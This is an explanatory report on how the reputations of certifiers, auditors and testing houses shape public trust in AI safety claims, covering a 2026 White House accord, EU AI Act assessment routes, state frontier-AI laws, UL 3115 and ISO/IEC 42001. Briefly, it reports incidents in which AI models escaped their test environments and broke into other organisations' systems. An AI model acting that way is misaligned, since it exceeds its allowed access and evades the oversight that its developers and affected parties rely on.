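# How the reputation of certifiers shapes public trust in AI safety claims

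## Who vouches for the safety of an AI system

An AI safety claim is a statement that an AI system, such as the model behind a chatbot, will not cause a particular harm, or will cause it only very rarely. The claim usually comes from the developer, the company that built the system, and hardly anyone outside the company can check it. Customers, regulators and the public therefore rely on their judgement of whoever vouches for the claim. This is often a certifier, an organisation that publicly states that a product, system or company meets set criteria. Testing laboratories, standards bodies and accounting firms have built their reputations over decades, and people recognise their names on electrical goods and company accounts. In September 2026, six large AI companies promised the White House that they would bring in outside auditors, which made it a practical question whether those reputations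 can carry over to AI and whether the public would be right to rely on them.

### Why people judge the voucher

Economists classify a product's qualities by when a buyer can judge them. A buyer can see a coat's colour before paying and learns how warm it is by wearing it. Credence qualities are those a buyer can't judge even after using the product. The safety of a complex product is a credence quality because the failures that matter are rare. A driver who never crashes, for example, never learns whether the airbag would have worked.

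Ordinary use gives people little evidence about rare harms. If a system has run n times without a failure, and the runs were alike and independent, one can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that it fails less often than about 3 times in n. Ruling out a harm that occurs once in a million uses, at the same confidence, would take about three million uses without that harm. Someone who has had a thousand pleasant conversations with a chatbot has learned almost nothing about whether the same model would help a stranger build a weapon. The developer may also replace the model next month, and the user's experience with the old model may not apply to the new one.

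This ignorance costs money as well as sleep. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, treat it as a market failure: large companies hold back from AI because they cannot measure its risks, and some suppliers have resorted to unlimited indemnities to keep their sales up. They write the value of an AI investment to a cautious buyer as

RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

where E(X) is the average return the buyer expects, σ(X) is how widely the outcome might vary, and λ is how much the buyer dislikes that variation. Take an expected return of 100, a spread of 40 and a λ of 1, and the investment is worth 60. Now let a certificate persuade the buyer that the spread is only 10. The value rises to 90, and a sale that looked doubtful goes through.

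The certificate in this example changed only the buyer's estimate. An empty certificate that the buyer believed would also have produced 90. The formula has another gap, which Tomei and colleagues acknowledge. It counts the buyer's own gains and losses but leaves out harm to bystanders unless somebody deliberately adds it. Buyers left to themselves will probably ask for less checking than the people who live with the consequences would want.

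### The chain behind a certificate

Putting a certification mark on a toaster involves four jobs. A committee of engineers, manufacturers and others writes the standard, which specifies, for example, how hot the outer casing may get and how to measure it. A laboratory takes those measurements on samples and writes a report. A certifier uses the report to decide whether the toaster meets the standard and, if it does, licenses the manufacturer to print the mark, which the certifier owns and only products that meet the criteria may carry. The certifier normally returns to inspect the factory and can withdraw the mark. An accreditation body, usually a national one such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, formally checks that the laboratory and the certifier are competent and impartial.

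One organisation may do more than one of these jobs, and the public tends to confuse them. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), for example, publishes standards but does not certify anyone. An accreditation body checks that the testers are competent and have no stake in the result, but does not retest the product itself.

A shopper who trusts the mark is relying on all four, but has probably heard of only one. A good reputation at one point in the chain cannot make up for a weakness at another. If a scrupulous laboratory tests a product against a poor standard, its certificate will be accurate but of little worth. The standard is rarely the problem with toasters, because engineers have long known how they injure people, but it may well be with AI. Existing AI standards, including ISO/IEC 42001 for a company's management of AI and UL 3115 for products that contain it,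 are still young.

### What the assessor did, and what the certificate covers

People use "certified", "audited", "evaluated" and "rated" almost interchangeably in talk about AI. The words describe different work.

- **Certification** ends in a yes or a no against published criteria.
- **An audit** is an examination of a company's accounts, operations or compliance. Tomei and colleagues describe certification as something that often follows an audit, as formal recognition that the company meets a benchmark.
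- **An evaluation**, as AI researchers use the word, is an experiment on the model itself: can it find an unknown flaw in a piece of software, or talk a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure? Evaluators may report a score with no pass mark attached.
- **A rating** is an opinion on a scale, such as the letter grades that credit rating agencies give to bonds.

In a first-party assessment, or self-assessment, the developer judges its own AI system. In a second-party assessment, a customer inspects its supplier's system. In a third-party assessment, an organisation that is neither the developer nor its customer judges the system. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses "third-party" loosely, for outsiders who assess, evaluate, audit or verify. It supports using them because they have fewer conflicts of interest and offer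 a wider range of expertise than one company has on its own staff.

The scope of an assessment is what the assessor examined. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that when major risks fall outside the scope, customers may mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so she has an interest in buyers learning to tell careful reports from thin ones, but her warning is still valid. Three claims about AI are especially easy to confuse.

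The narrowest safety claim is that a specific product passed specific tests. It applies to one version, on one date, under the conditions the testers chose. A new version needs new tests, and AI products change often.

A second claim is that *this company has a sound management process*. An auditor who supports it has checked that somebody is responsible for each risk, that staff follow written procedures, and that problems reach people who can fix them. A well-run company can still build a dangerous model. Some sellers now offer this claim and the narrower one together. Desai describes a joint offering that pairs SOC 2 examinations, in which accountants report on a company's controls, with a certificate based on quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

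The public most wants to know whether a model will cause catastrophic harm. A claim that it will not is a forecast about uses nobody has tried yet, some of them by people trying to get around the safeguards. Assessors have no settled method for certifying such a claim. The Center for Democracy and Technology points out that evaluations often fail to measure what they are meant to, that it is hard to foresee how people will use or misuse a system, and that there is little agreement on the main risks. A company could therefore hold valid certificates for its product and its management while the claim about catastrophic harm remained unproven. A reader who sees a familiar mark on the company's website may well assume that it covers all three claims.

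### Trust and warranted trust

Trust here means willingness to rely on a system without checking it, which surveys and sales figures can measure. Trust is warranted when it rises and falls with how safe the system really is. A certifier could increase trust without making it more warranted.

How strongly a certificate indicates that an AI system is safe depends on how often the certifier rejects unsafe systems. Suppose that four in five systems are safe, and that a strict certifier passes 95 per cent of the safe ones and 10 per cent of the unsafe ones. By Bayes' rule, its certificate multiplies the odds that a system is safe by 95/10, or 9.5. The odds rise from 4 to 1 to 38 to 1, and the probability from 80 per cent to about 97 per cent. If a lax certifier also passes 95 per cent of the safe systems but 90 per cent of the unsafe ones, its certificate multiplies the odds by only 95/90, and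 the probability rises from 80 per cent to about 81 per cent.

A strict certifier and a lax one issue much the same certificate. The public sees the certifier's name but not how often it passes unsafe systems, which in AI the certifier may not know either. If the lax certifier is more famous, perhaps because it earned a good reputation certifying another kind of product, its certificate will raise trust more even though it is weaker evidence of safety. People can also trust a system less than the evidence supports when they ignore a strict certifier they have never heard of.

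### The White House accord

In the United States, the present arrangement for frontier AI, the most capable models, rests largely on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a short document that President Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" here refers broadly to AI, not to machines cleverer than people (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Trump signed an order the same day to replace the older term with this one, and the White House announced the order in a *Fact Sheet* (2026).

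*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon are not among them. The signing followed a series of incidents in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta escaped their test environments, in some cases into other organisations' systems.

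The companies agreed that anyone who trains and deploys frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
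3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone above and sees that the company acts on them.

This arrangement applies to AI models the scheme that listed companies usually use for their financial accounts (operating controls, internal audit, external audit, audit committee). It therefore mainly concerns the second of the three claims, the one about management. The external auditor in the third layer reports on whether the company's controls work, which does not establish that the model is safe.

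Compared with the toaster, the accord leaves much of the chain empty.

| Job | Toaster | AI model under the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | A standards committee | The companies themselves |
| Testing | A laboratory | The company's own team, and an outsider the company hires |
| Certifying | A certifier that owns a mark | Nobody |
| Accrediting | A national accreditation body | Nobody |

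The accord is also voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no mechanism for enforcing it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the document makes industry self-regulation Washington's formal response to the incidents. The signatories acknowledged that laws or regulations might eventually follow, and both Zuckerberg and Amodei called the accord a start. Critics add that it does not define independence.

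It also came without dates. Those arrived on 3 December 2026, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, had reported its creation two months earlier. Clayton is the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, so he knows the world of company audits well. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, each company undertook to do the following by 31 December 2026: form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and it will aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee. (The December list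 has SpaceX where the September one had xAI. Both are Musk's companies.)

The timetable and the job description both affect how much the auditors' reputations will be worth. Companies must hire an auditor a month before the minimum standards are due, and no date exists for finishing an audit, so a company could meet the December deadline with a signed contract and no findings. The job has also become less clearly defined. In September, the outsider was to assess whether controls work. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, quotes a White House statement under which the companies are to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". An accounting firm could plausibly do the September job, but the December wording, taken literally, calls for people who can test models.

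That makes the choice of auditor itself informative. The Reuters story of 4 December names no auditor for any of the six companies, which then had almost four weeks left.

### Four positions and five questions

Four main kinds of organisation could vouch for an AI system's safety. Some people would leave the job to the *developers*, who know their systems best and can publish what they find. Trump leaned this way at the signing, when he told reporters how hard it is for an outsider "to come out and get into these models". Others prefer *established institutions*, meaning the testing houses, standards bodies and audit firms that already have procedures and a public reputation. A third group favours *specialist evaluators*, smaller organisations whose staff run experiments on frontier models, sometimes while embedded in an AI company with access close to an employee's. A fourth group wants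 a *publicly supervised body* that answers to government and not only to the company it examines.

Several parties often share the job of vouching for an AI system's safety. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, describes California's frontier AI law, SB 53, as a mixed approach in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies get the power to verify it. Desai wants technical evaluators and assurance professionals to work together, since neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything.

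Five questions divide the camps:

1. Does fear of losing its good name keep a certifier honest? The case for established institutions leans heavily on a yes.
2. Credit rating agencies had famous names too, and before 2008 they gave top grades to securities that then collapsed. Would the causes of that failure be present in AI?
3. Can a certifier stay independent under issuer-pays, the arrangement in which the party being assessed chooses and pays the assessor? The worry is capture, the bending of an assessor's judgement towards the interests of those it assesses.
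4. Can existing tests measure the new risks at all? If they cannot, it matters much less who runs them.
5. Does the public care who certifies, or does any official-looking mark do the same work?

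## The case for relying on developers' own assessments

An AI model's developer knows it better than anyone else who might vouch for it. The developer's engineers chose the training data, watched the model change as it trained, and can run it with the safeguards switched off. An outside assessor may get a few weeks with a nearly finished version. Developers also employ many of the people who know how to design the tests. Ziosi and colleagues cite this expertise in explaining why California's law leaves the design of safety practices to the companies.

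Defenders of self-assessment also point to speed. A standards committee can take years to agree on a text, and a developer may release several models in that time. A developer can rewrite a test in the week it learns of a new danger. Ziosi and colleagues describe lawmakers as facing an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench rules that don't work and waiting may leave the public exposed. If developers also have to publish what they find, lawmakers get evidence they can use to write better rules later.

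Developers also have more to lose from a mistake than outside assessors do. A developer whose model helps somebody attack a hospital can expect lawsuits and lost customers, and its whole business may depend on that model. An outside assessor that missed the danger would lose a client and some of its reputation. Hiring an outsider also would not solve the hardest problem, because the unreliable evaluations that the Center for Democracy and Technology warns about affect developers and outsiders alike. When nobody has a dependable test, the developer may well be able to make the best-informed guess.

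Self-assessment also has a long record outside AI. Many ordinary products reach the shops on nothing more than their maker's word.

### The maker's declaration and the CE mark

A supplier's declaration of conformity is a signed statement in which a manufacturer names a product, lists the rules or standards it meets, and takes responsibility for the claim. The product doesn't have to be examined by anyone outside the company. In the United States, makers of computers and printers use these declarations to state that their equipment won't cause harmful radio interference.

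In the European Union, the CE mark on toys, chargers and many other goods is based on a similar declaration. Manufacturers print the mark themselves to state that the product meets EU law. The toaster from the previous section could be sold in Europe this way, because EU rules for household electrical goods don't require a certifier, though a manufacturer can choose to add a certifier's mark.

A shopper can easily take the CE mark as a sign that an outside body has checked the product. For riskier products, the law may require a check by a notified body, an organisation that a member state has approved to assess products of that kind. A four-digit number beside the mark then identifies the body, but the shopper has to know to look for it. High-risk AI systems will carry the same mark, whether a notified body assessed the system or the developer did so alone.

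Letting manufacturers declare that their own products meet a standard works tolerably well for toasters because somebody else writes the standard, inspectors can buy and measure a toaster and order a recall, and a bad design usually becomes obvious once thousands of people own one. The system therefore depends little on the manufacturers' honesty. The case for relying on AI developers' own assessments depends on how far these conditions hold for AI.

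### Who may assess themselves under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, sets requirements for high-risk systems in areas such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Before selling such a system, its provider (usually the developer) must show that it meets them. Either the provider does the checking, under a route called internal control, or an outside assessor called a notified body does.

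The choice of route depends first on why the system counts as high-risk. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, as listed in Annex III of the Act, and others because they are part of a product, such as a lift, that EU safety law already covers. The table combines the rules in the European Commission's *Article 43* with the amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026.

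| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as hiring, education, credit scoring and border control | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, if standards are missing or the provider has applied only part of them | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
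| AI in products such as toys, lifts and medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires | 2 August 2028 |

Harmonised standards are European standards that the EU accepts as a way of meeting its legal requirements. The Commission can also issue its own substitutes, called common specifications. When a biometric system built for police, immigration or asylum authorities needs outside assessment, a public authority acts as the notified body. Providers of other biometric systems may choose any notified body.

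The product row includes a good deal of self-assessment, because some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own goods if it follows harmonised standards. A manufacturer that adds high-risk AI keeps that option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for the AI. The 2026 amendments state this explicitly. They also move machinery out of the scheme, and its AI requirements are to come through the EU's separate machinery law by 2 August 2028.

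*Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, a copy of the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, sets out three steps for internal control. The provider checks that its quality management system complies with the Act. It then examines its technical documentation to see whether the AI system meets the requirements. Finally, it checks that its design process and its plans for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. A notified body covers similar ground, so the main difference is who reviews the documentation. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and then keeps the management system under surveillance.

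Under the EU AI Act, providers of biometric systems may assess themselves only against a standard that somebody else wrote. For hiring, credit and the other uses in Annex III, providers will assess themselves even if no harmonised standard exists. The standards are late, and the European Union gave this as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules, which were originally due to apply from August 2026. The Commission may later require notified bodies, which are independent assessors, to check these uses too, but it must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether the bodies have enough capacity. The EU therefore seems to allow self-assessment partly because it has too few assessors, as well as because it has confidence in developers.

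By contrast, one new EU provision does not let some providers choose their own assessor. The EU's AI Office now supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If such a system is high-risk and needs outside assessment (in practice, mainly biometric systems), the Commission must assign a notified body to do the work on its behalf, at the provider's expense.

A substantial change to a high-risk system requires a new assessment, unless the provider planned and documented the change at the start. Systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are largely exempt until their design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

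None of these routes produces a certificate for a frontier model. A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose models, and under it the developers of the most powerful ones evaluate their own models under the Commission's supervision. Europe therefore also starts from self-assessment on catastrophic risk.

### What developers publish

Developers of frontier models publish their self-assessments in three kinds of document. A *safety framework* sets out in advance which capabilities would be dangerous, how the company promises to test for them, and what it promises to do if a model has them. A *system card* is released with a particular model and reports the tests, the results and the safeguards. A *risk report* gives an argument, based on this kind of evidence, about how likely the company's models are to cause serious harm.

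An outside reader can learn a lot from developers' own assessments. Comparing a model's system card with the company's safety framework shows whether the company says it ran the tests it promised, and whether it released a model that had crossed one of its own thresholds. Comparing successive cards may show that the company dropped a test without saying so. However, the reader can't rerun the tests and sees only the ones the company chose to report.

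Two American states have turned parts of this practice into law. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed an amendment to the state's RAISE Act in March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Both laws place their main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenues above $500 million. Both define catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion of damage, through weapons, crimes a model commits without human supervision, or a model escaping control.

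The law recorded in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, requires these companies to publish a framework covering ten subjects, including danger thresholds, cybersecurity and the use of outside assessors. They must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, either separately or as part of a system card. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Companies must describe their approach to using outside assessors, but they don't have to hire any.

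Much of the information is withheld from the public. Companies may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided they describe and justify the redactions where they can and keep the full text for five years. They submit their assessments of the risks of using models internally to a state office in confidence, and these assessments are exempt from California's public records law.

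The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which amended the RAISE Act, copies most of this but differs in some ways.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| The framework describes | How the company "approaches" each subject | "In detail" how it "handles" each subject |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |
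| Office that receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

### Choosing the tests and the wording

The main objection to relying on developers' own assessments is that the party with the most to gain from a good result chooses the tests and writes the summary. Suppose an unsafe model has an even chance of failing any one test, and the results are independent. An assessor who must report a single test named in advance will catch the model half the time. A developer that runs five tests and publishes the best result will have a pass to report about 97 per cent of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). This can happen without anyone lying, because the developer's staff may sincerely believe that the failed tests were poorly designed.

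Candour also costs money. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* that a company with a frank system card shows regulators, plaintiffs and competitors where its product is weak, while a rival that discloses little avoids this exposure. They argue that the frank company earns only limited trust in return because nobody has verified its disclosures. Their publisher, the Digital Trust Council, advocates certification and so has a stake in this conclusion, but the incentive they describe is plausible. They also note that internal safety work can shrink with little outside notice, citing Meta's disbanding of its Responsible AI team and Microsoft's closure of its Ethics & Society division.

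Defenders reply that publication and liability keep developers in check. A published framework gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to, and under both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework or for making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Critics can also scrutinize what a company publishes, as METR, an independent evaluation group, did with part of a risk report by Anthropic. SB 53, unlike the RAISE Act, also protects employees who manage catastrophic risks and report a serious danger or a breach of the law. This may be its best safeguard against selective reporting, because those employees know which tests the company left out.

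Publication deters false statements better than it deters selective reporting. Both laws excuse a statement that a company made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances, which would probably protect a developer that had convinced itself to discount an unfavorable result. Neither sets a minimum standard for the framework, so a company that fears a fine can promise less. A California Assembly analysis described SB 53 as "very light-touch". The state can read reports and sue, but SB 53 gives it no right to run its own tests on a model. Publication can also win trust that the contents don't justify. Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, found that transparency was among the strongest influences on people's trust in hypothetical AI companies.

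The incidents of 2026 exposed another gap. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake. The law's definitions suggest why it did not apply. A break-in by a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone, causes harm on the catastrophic scale, or involves the model deceiving its own developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. A company can therefore have a serious failure without having to report it.

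Liability is weaker still, at least under these two laws. California's largest fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company in this group, which takes in $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry and traded away provisions on liability. The RAISE Act gives injured people no new right to sue. Both laws leave existing remedies in place, so a victim could still sue for negligence, but would have to prove that the developer was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm. The EU's fines are larger. A provider that breaks the rules for high-risk systems risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

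That leaves the threat of commercial loss, which depends on whether buyers and investors can tell careful developers from careless ones. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, in which 73 per cent thought that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14 per cent rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. Investors would certainly notice a disaster, but a developer can lose no more than it owns, and the damage from a catastrophe could be far greater. The threat of loss is therefore a weaker restraint on catastrophic risks than on ordinary ones.

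## The case for established testing houses and audit firms

Many people would rather have AI systems assessed by an outside organisation the public already trusts than by the developer, and several such organisations have offered to do this work. UL Solutions, the American company behind the UL mark on electrical goods, began offering certificates for AI products in November 2025. Germany's TÜV companies, which inspect cars and machinery, are preparing to assess AI under the EU's AI Act. BSI, which publishes Britain's national standards and also runs a certification business, has advised companies on the same law in *How to prepare for conformity assessments related to the EU AI Act*. The large accounting firms sell reports on AI alongside their audits of company accounts.

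The most obvious advantage of established testing houses and audit firms is that people recognize their names. In 1998, UL marks appeared on more than 14 billion new products, according to Wernick's *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc*. Probably few people outside AI could name a specialist AI evaluator. Rajiv Dattani, whose start-up AIUC certified an AI agent built by the accounting firm KPMG, said in KPMG's announcement that the firm had "a 150-year legacy built on trust" and that the trust "now extends to AI". But KPMG earned that trust by auditing accounts, and it reasonably extends to AI only as far as the same skills apply.

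Testing houses have learned new skills many times before. UL listed its first mainframe computer in 1953 and helped develop a standard for software in programmable components in 1998. When it began testing cash machines in 1979, it checked that a skilled burglar with sophisticated tools could not get into one within 15 minutes. That test is fairly similar to the way researchers now attack AI systems to find their weaknesses, since both depend on an intelligent opponent.

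Established certifiers also have written procedures that outsiders inspect. The Standards Council of Canada's *Scope of Accreditation* (2024) records that the council has accredited UL since October 1992. The council now applies ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for organisations that certify products. But accreditation covers only the kinds of work the accreditor lists, and this list dates from ten months before UL published its criteria for AI. A buyer who cares about accreditation would need to ask whether it covers the AI certificate too.

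Accountants argue that their professional discipline suits them to AI assurance. Melissa Robertson of CPA Canada, the national accountants' body, says in National Law Review's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* that accounting is a regulated profession with established processes and standards. Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* describes a joint report that reaches the same conclusion. Desai adds that the profession has spent decades on rules for competence, independence and quality review. All of them speak for people who would earn money from AI assurance, and some firms already do. PwC sells a service called Assurance for AI, and KPMG offers to monitor how clients' AI agents behave, as Bramwell reports in *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings*.

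Accountants have the strongest claim to the work they have always done, checking whether a company's controls exist and whether staff use them. Their claim to run experiments on models is weaker because they have less practice and may not get the access they need. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* notes that AI developers rarely give outsiders enough access to check the software.

Supporters also argue that a testing house has reason to be careful with AI systems, because passing a dangerous one could lose it customers for its toaster and lift tests. However, TÜV Rheinland was already famous when it certified the French company PIP, which was filling breast implants with industrial silicone.

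### How Underwriters Laboratories earned its name

UL Solutions grew out of Underwriters Laboratories, which is perhaps the best precedent for a certifier winning public trust in an alarming new technology. The 1893 World's Fair in Chicago had more than 100,000 electric bulbs. Wernick writes that fires kept breaking out and igniting the cheap jute covering the Palace of Electricity. Local fire insurers asked William Henry Merrill, a young electrical inspector, to find out whether the wiring was to blame. According to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*, the fair ended without a major electrical fire and helped show that people could use alternating current safely.

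Merrill then used money from two insurers' associations to open a laboratory above a fire station, with two employees and $350 of equipment. His first report, in March 1894, was on an asbestos paper sold as insulation, which its manufacturer claimed would neither burn nor absorb water. Merrill could not make it burn, but it did absorb water, so it was no good as insulation.

The laboratory published its first list of approved electrical goods in 1898. In 1905 it began inspecting factories, which made it harder for a manufacturer to submit a good sample and then sell something worse, and by 1907 it had inspectors in 67 cities. It was also willing to refuse popular products. Electric irons sold well after 1912 but often started fires, and UL did not list one until 1926, when a model with automatic temperature control passed its tests. Merrill attributed the laboratory's growth to its fairness.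 In his introduction to Brearley's *A Symbol of Safety* (1923), a book whose copyright UL owned, he recalled that the laboratory gave no opinion until engineers in separate territories had reviewed it.

The insurers that funded UL lost money whenever a faulty product burned down a building they had insured, so UL would have harmed its own backers by passing dangerous goods. Fires were common enough that insurers could have noticed from their claims if listed goods were no safer than others. Insurers also gave manufacturers a reason to submit their products. UL's 1901 charter referred to recommending appliances to insurance organisations, and in the early 1920s aircraft owners needed a UL certificate to get insurance.

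Insurers funded the laboratory directly for 22 years, until manufacturers' fees became enough to support it in 1916. UL Solutions, which now does the testing and certifying, is listed on the New York Stock Exchange. UL therefore earned its early reputation under a financial arrangement that no longer exists.

### UL 3115 for products that contain AI

UL Solutions certifies AI products against UL 3115, which it published on 31 October 2025. UL 3115 is an Outline of Investigation, a set of criteria that UL writes for a new technology with no UL Standard. Panels that include manufacturers, regulators and consumer groups vote on full standards. UL can revise an outline much faster, which is useful with AI, but the company selling the certificate also writes an outline's criteria.

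The outline applies to any product or system that contains AI, and assessors can use it alongside the product's ordinary standard. A cleaning robot, for instance, would still need its electrical tests. When UL Solutions (2025) launched the service, it said assessors would examine robustness, reliability, transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and security. They judge these qualities against the product's intended use, according to UL Solutions' *AI Safety Certification and Stewardship Services*, and the maker remains responsible for design and operation.

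UL Solutions (2026) announced the first two certificates on 12 March 2026. One went to the energy company Qcells for an AI agent that forecasts a data centre's energy supply and demand and coordinates its on-site power. The other went to Omniconn, a company in the United Arab Emirates, for version 4.0 of a platform that connects a building's cooling, sensors and fire alarms. If the sunny side of an office block warms up faster than usual, the platform can suggest more cooling there, which the building's staff can accept, change or reject. According to UL Solutions' *Advancing Trust in AI-Enabled Smart Building Operations*, the assessors looked for explanations that operators can understand, a way for operators to override the AI, clear accountability and suitable cybersecurity.

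It is less clear how much testing UL did. In its account of the Omniconn work, UL mentions a review of documents and processes with "targeted technical examination". Two months after the first certificates, however, UL's chief scientist, Robert Slone, said in UL Solutions' *Building Trust in AI* (2026) that the company was delivering these services "entirely through document review", with no physical testing. Later in the same interview he said that "we test how a system responds under different conditions". The statements may be compatible if UL's engineers study results from the maker's own tests, but a buyer would want to know whether UL tested the product itself, as Merrill did with the asbestos paper.

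A buyer can infer from a UL 3115 certificate that outside engineers examined the evidence for one version of a product in one use and found that it met UL's criteria. The certificate does not show that those engineers tried to make the product fail, or that the next version would pass. Slone himself says that certification does not mean a product is free of risk. UL's announcement reports the two passes but not how many applicants failed, so it is hard to tell how strict the assessors are.

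Some of the benefit may come before the certificate is issued. Omniconn had to write down who is responsible for decisions about AI risk and how operators learn of the system's limitations. This account comes from UL's marketing, but a company that has had to answer such questions is probably better prepared when something goes wrong.

### ISO/IEC 42001 for company management

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI. It sets requirements for a company's policies, roles and procedures, and the certificate is issued to the company, not to any model. At a company that sells software for screening job applicants, an auditor would ask who is responsible for the risk of unfair rejections, how staff assess that risk, how they handle complaints, and whether the records show that they follow their own procedures. The auditor would not normally test the software on a set of applications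 to see whom it rejects.

The chain of institutions behind this certificate is more complete than the one behind UL 3115. An international committee wrote the standard, and accreditation bodies check the certifiers. Accounting firms are also entering the market. The American firm Aprio obtained accreditation in July 2026, as O'Bannon (2026) reports in *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard*.

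A buyer may infer from a management-system certificate that the company's procedures were working when the auditor visited, but not that its model is accurate, fair or hard to misuse. The certificate still helps buyers choose between suppliers, because a company without such procedures will probably handle a failure badly. However, the company can replace the model under the same management system, and the auditor may not look at the change until the next visit. Buyers should also read the certificate's scope, because the company chooses which activities to put forward and may have left out the one they care about.

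### The TÜV companies and their AI Lab

TÜV stands for *Technischer Überwachungsverein*, or technical inspection association. The associations began by inspecting steam boilers in the nineteenth century, and German drivers now know the name from regular car inspections. *KI macht Fehler. Wie der TÜV sie daran hindern will* (Jürgens 2026), an article in the weekly Die Zeit, describes testers who pelt solar panels with hailstones and drive over charging cables to see how much they can take. Several separate companies share the TÜV name, so one company's mistake may damage the others' reputations.

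The AI Act is likely to bring these companies lucrative work, Jürgens writes, and their AI Lab is developing quality criteria and test methods for it. The lab is also helping to write a voluntary minimum quality standard with PwC Germany, the electrical engineers' association VDE and others, according to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Offerings for AI assurance & AI assessments*. With TÜV SÜD, the lab offers companies a free online tool that gives a first indication of their system's risk class under the Act.

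None of this is a certificate, and a buyer can infer nothing about a product's safety from its maker's use of the tool. Only notified bodies may carry out the outside assessments that the Act requires, and the procedures for designating them were still under way when TÜV SÜD described the tool. There may also be less of this work than the companies hoped, because providers of hiring and credit-scoring systems are allowed to assess their own systems.

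TÜV SÜD has introduced a voluntary mark for low-risk AI, such as factory robots that coordinate their routes. Valve World Expo's *New TÜV SÜD Certification Mark for Low Risk AI* explains that the tests differ by application and cover robustness, data handling, functional safety and energy efficiency. Someone buying such a robot may infer that TÜV SÜD checked it for that kind of work. However, "low risk" is a legal category under the Act, not a test result.

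For riskier systems, TÜV AUSTRIA (2024) has warned against certificates based only on "paper audits" and wants assessors to examine how the system performs. By that standard, UL's document review would not be enough for a high-risk system. TÜV AUSTRIA's *EU AI Act* sets out a more demanding method:

1. Define the intended use so precisely that testers can draw random cases from it.
2. Set a minimum level of performance that depends on the risk.
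3. Run a statistically valid test on an independent random sample.

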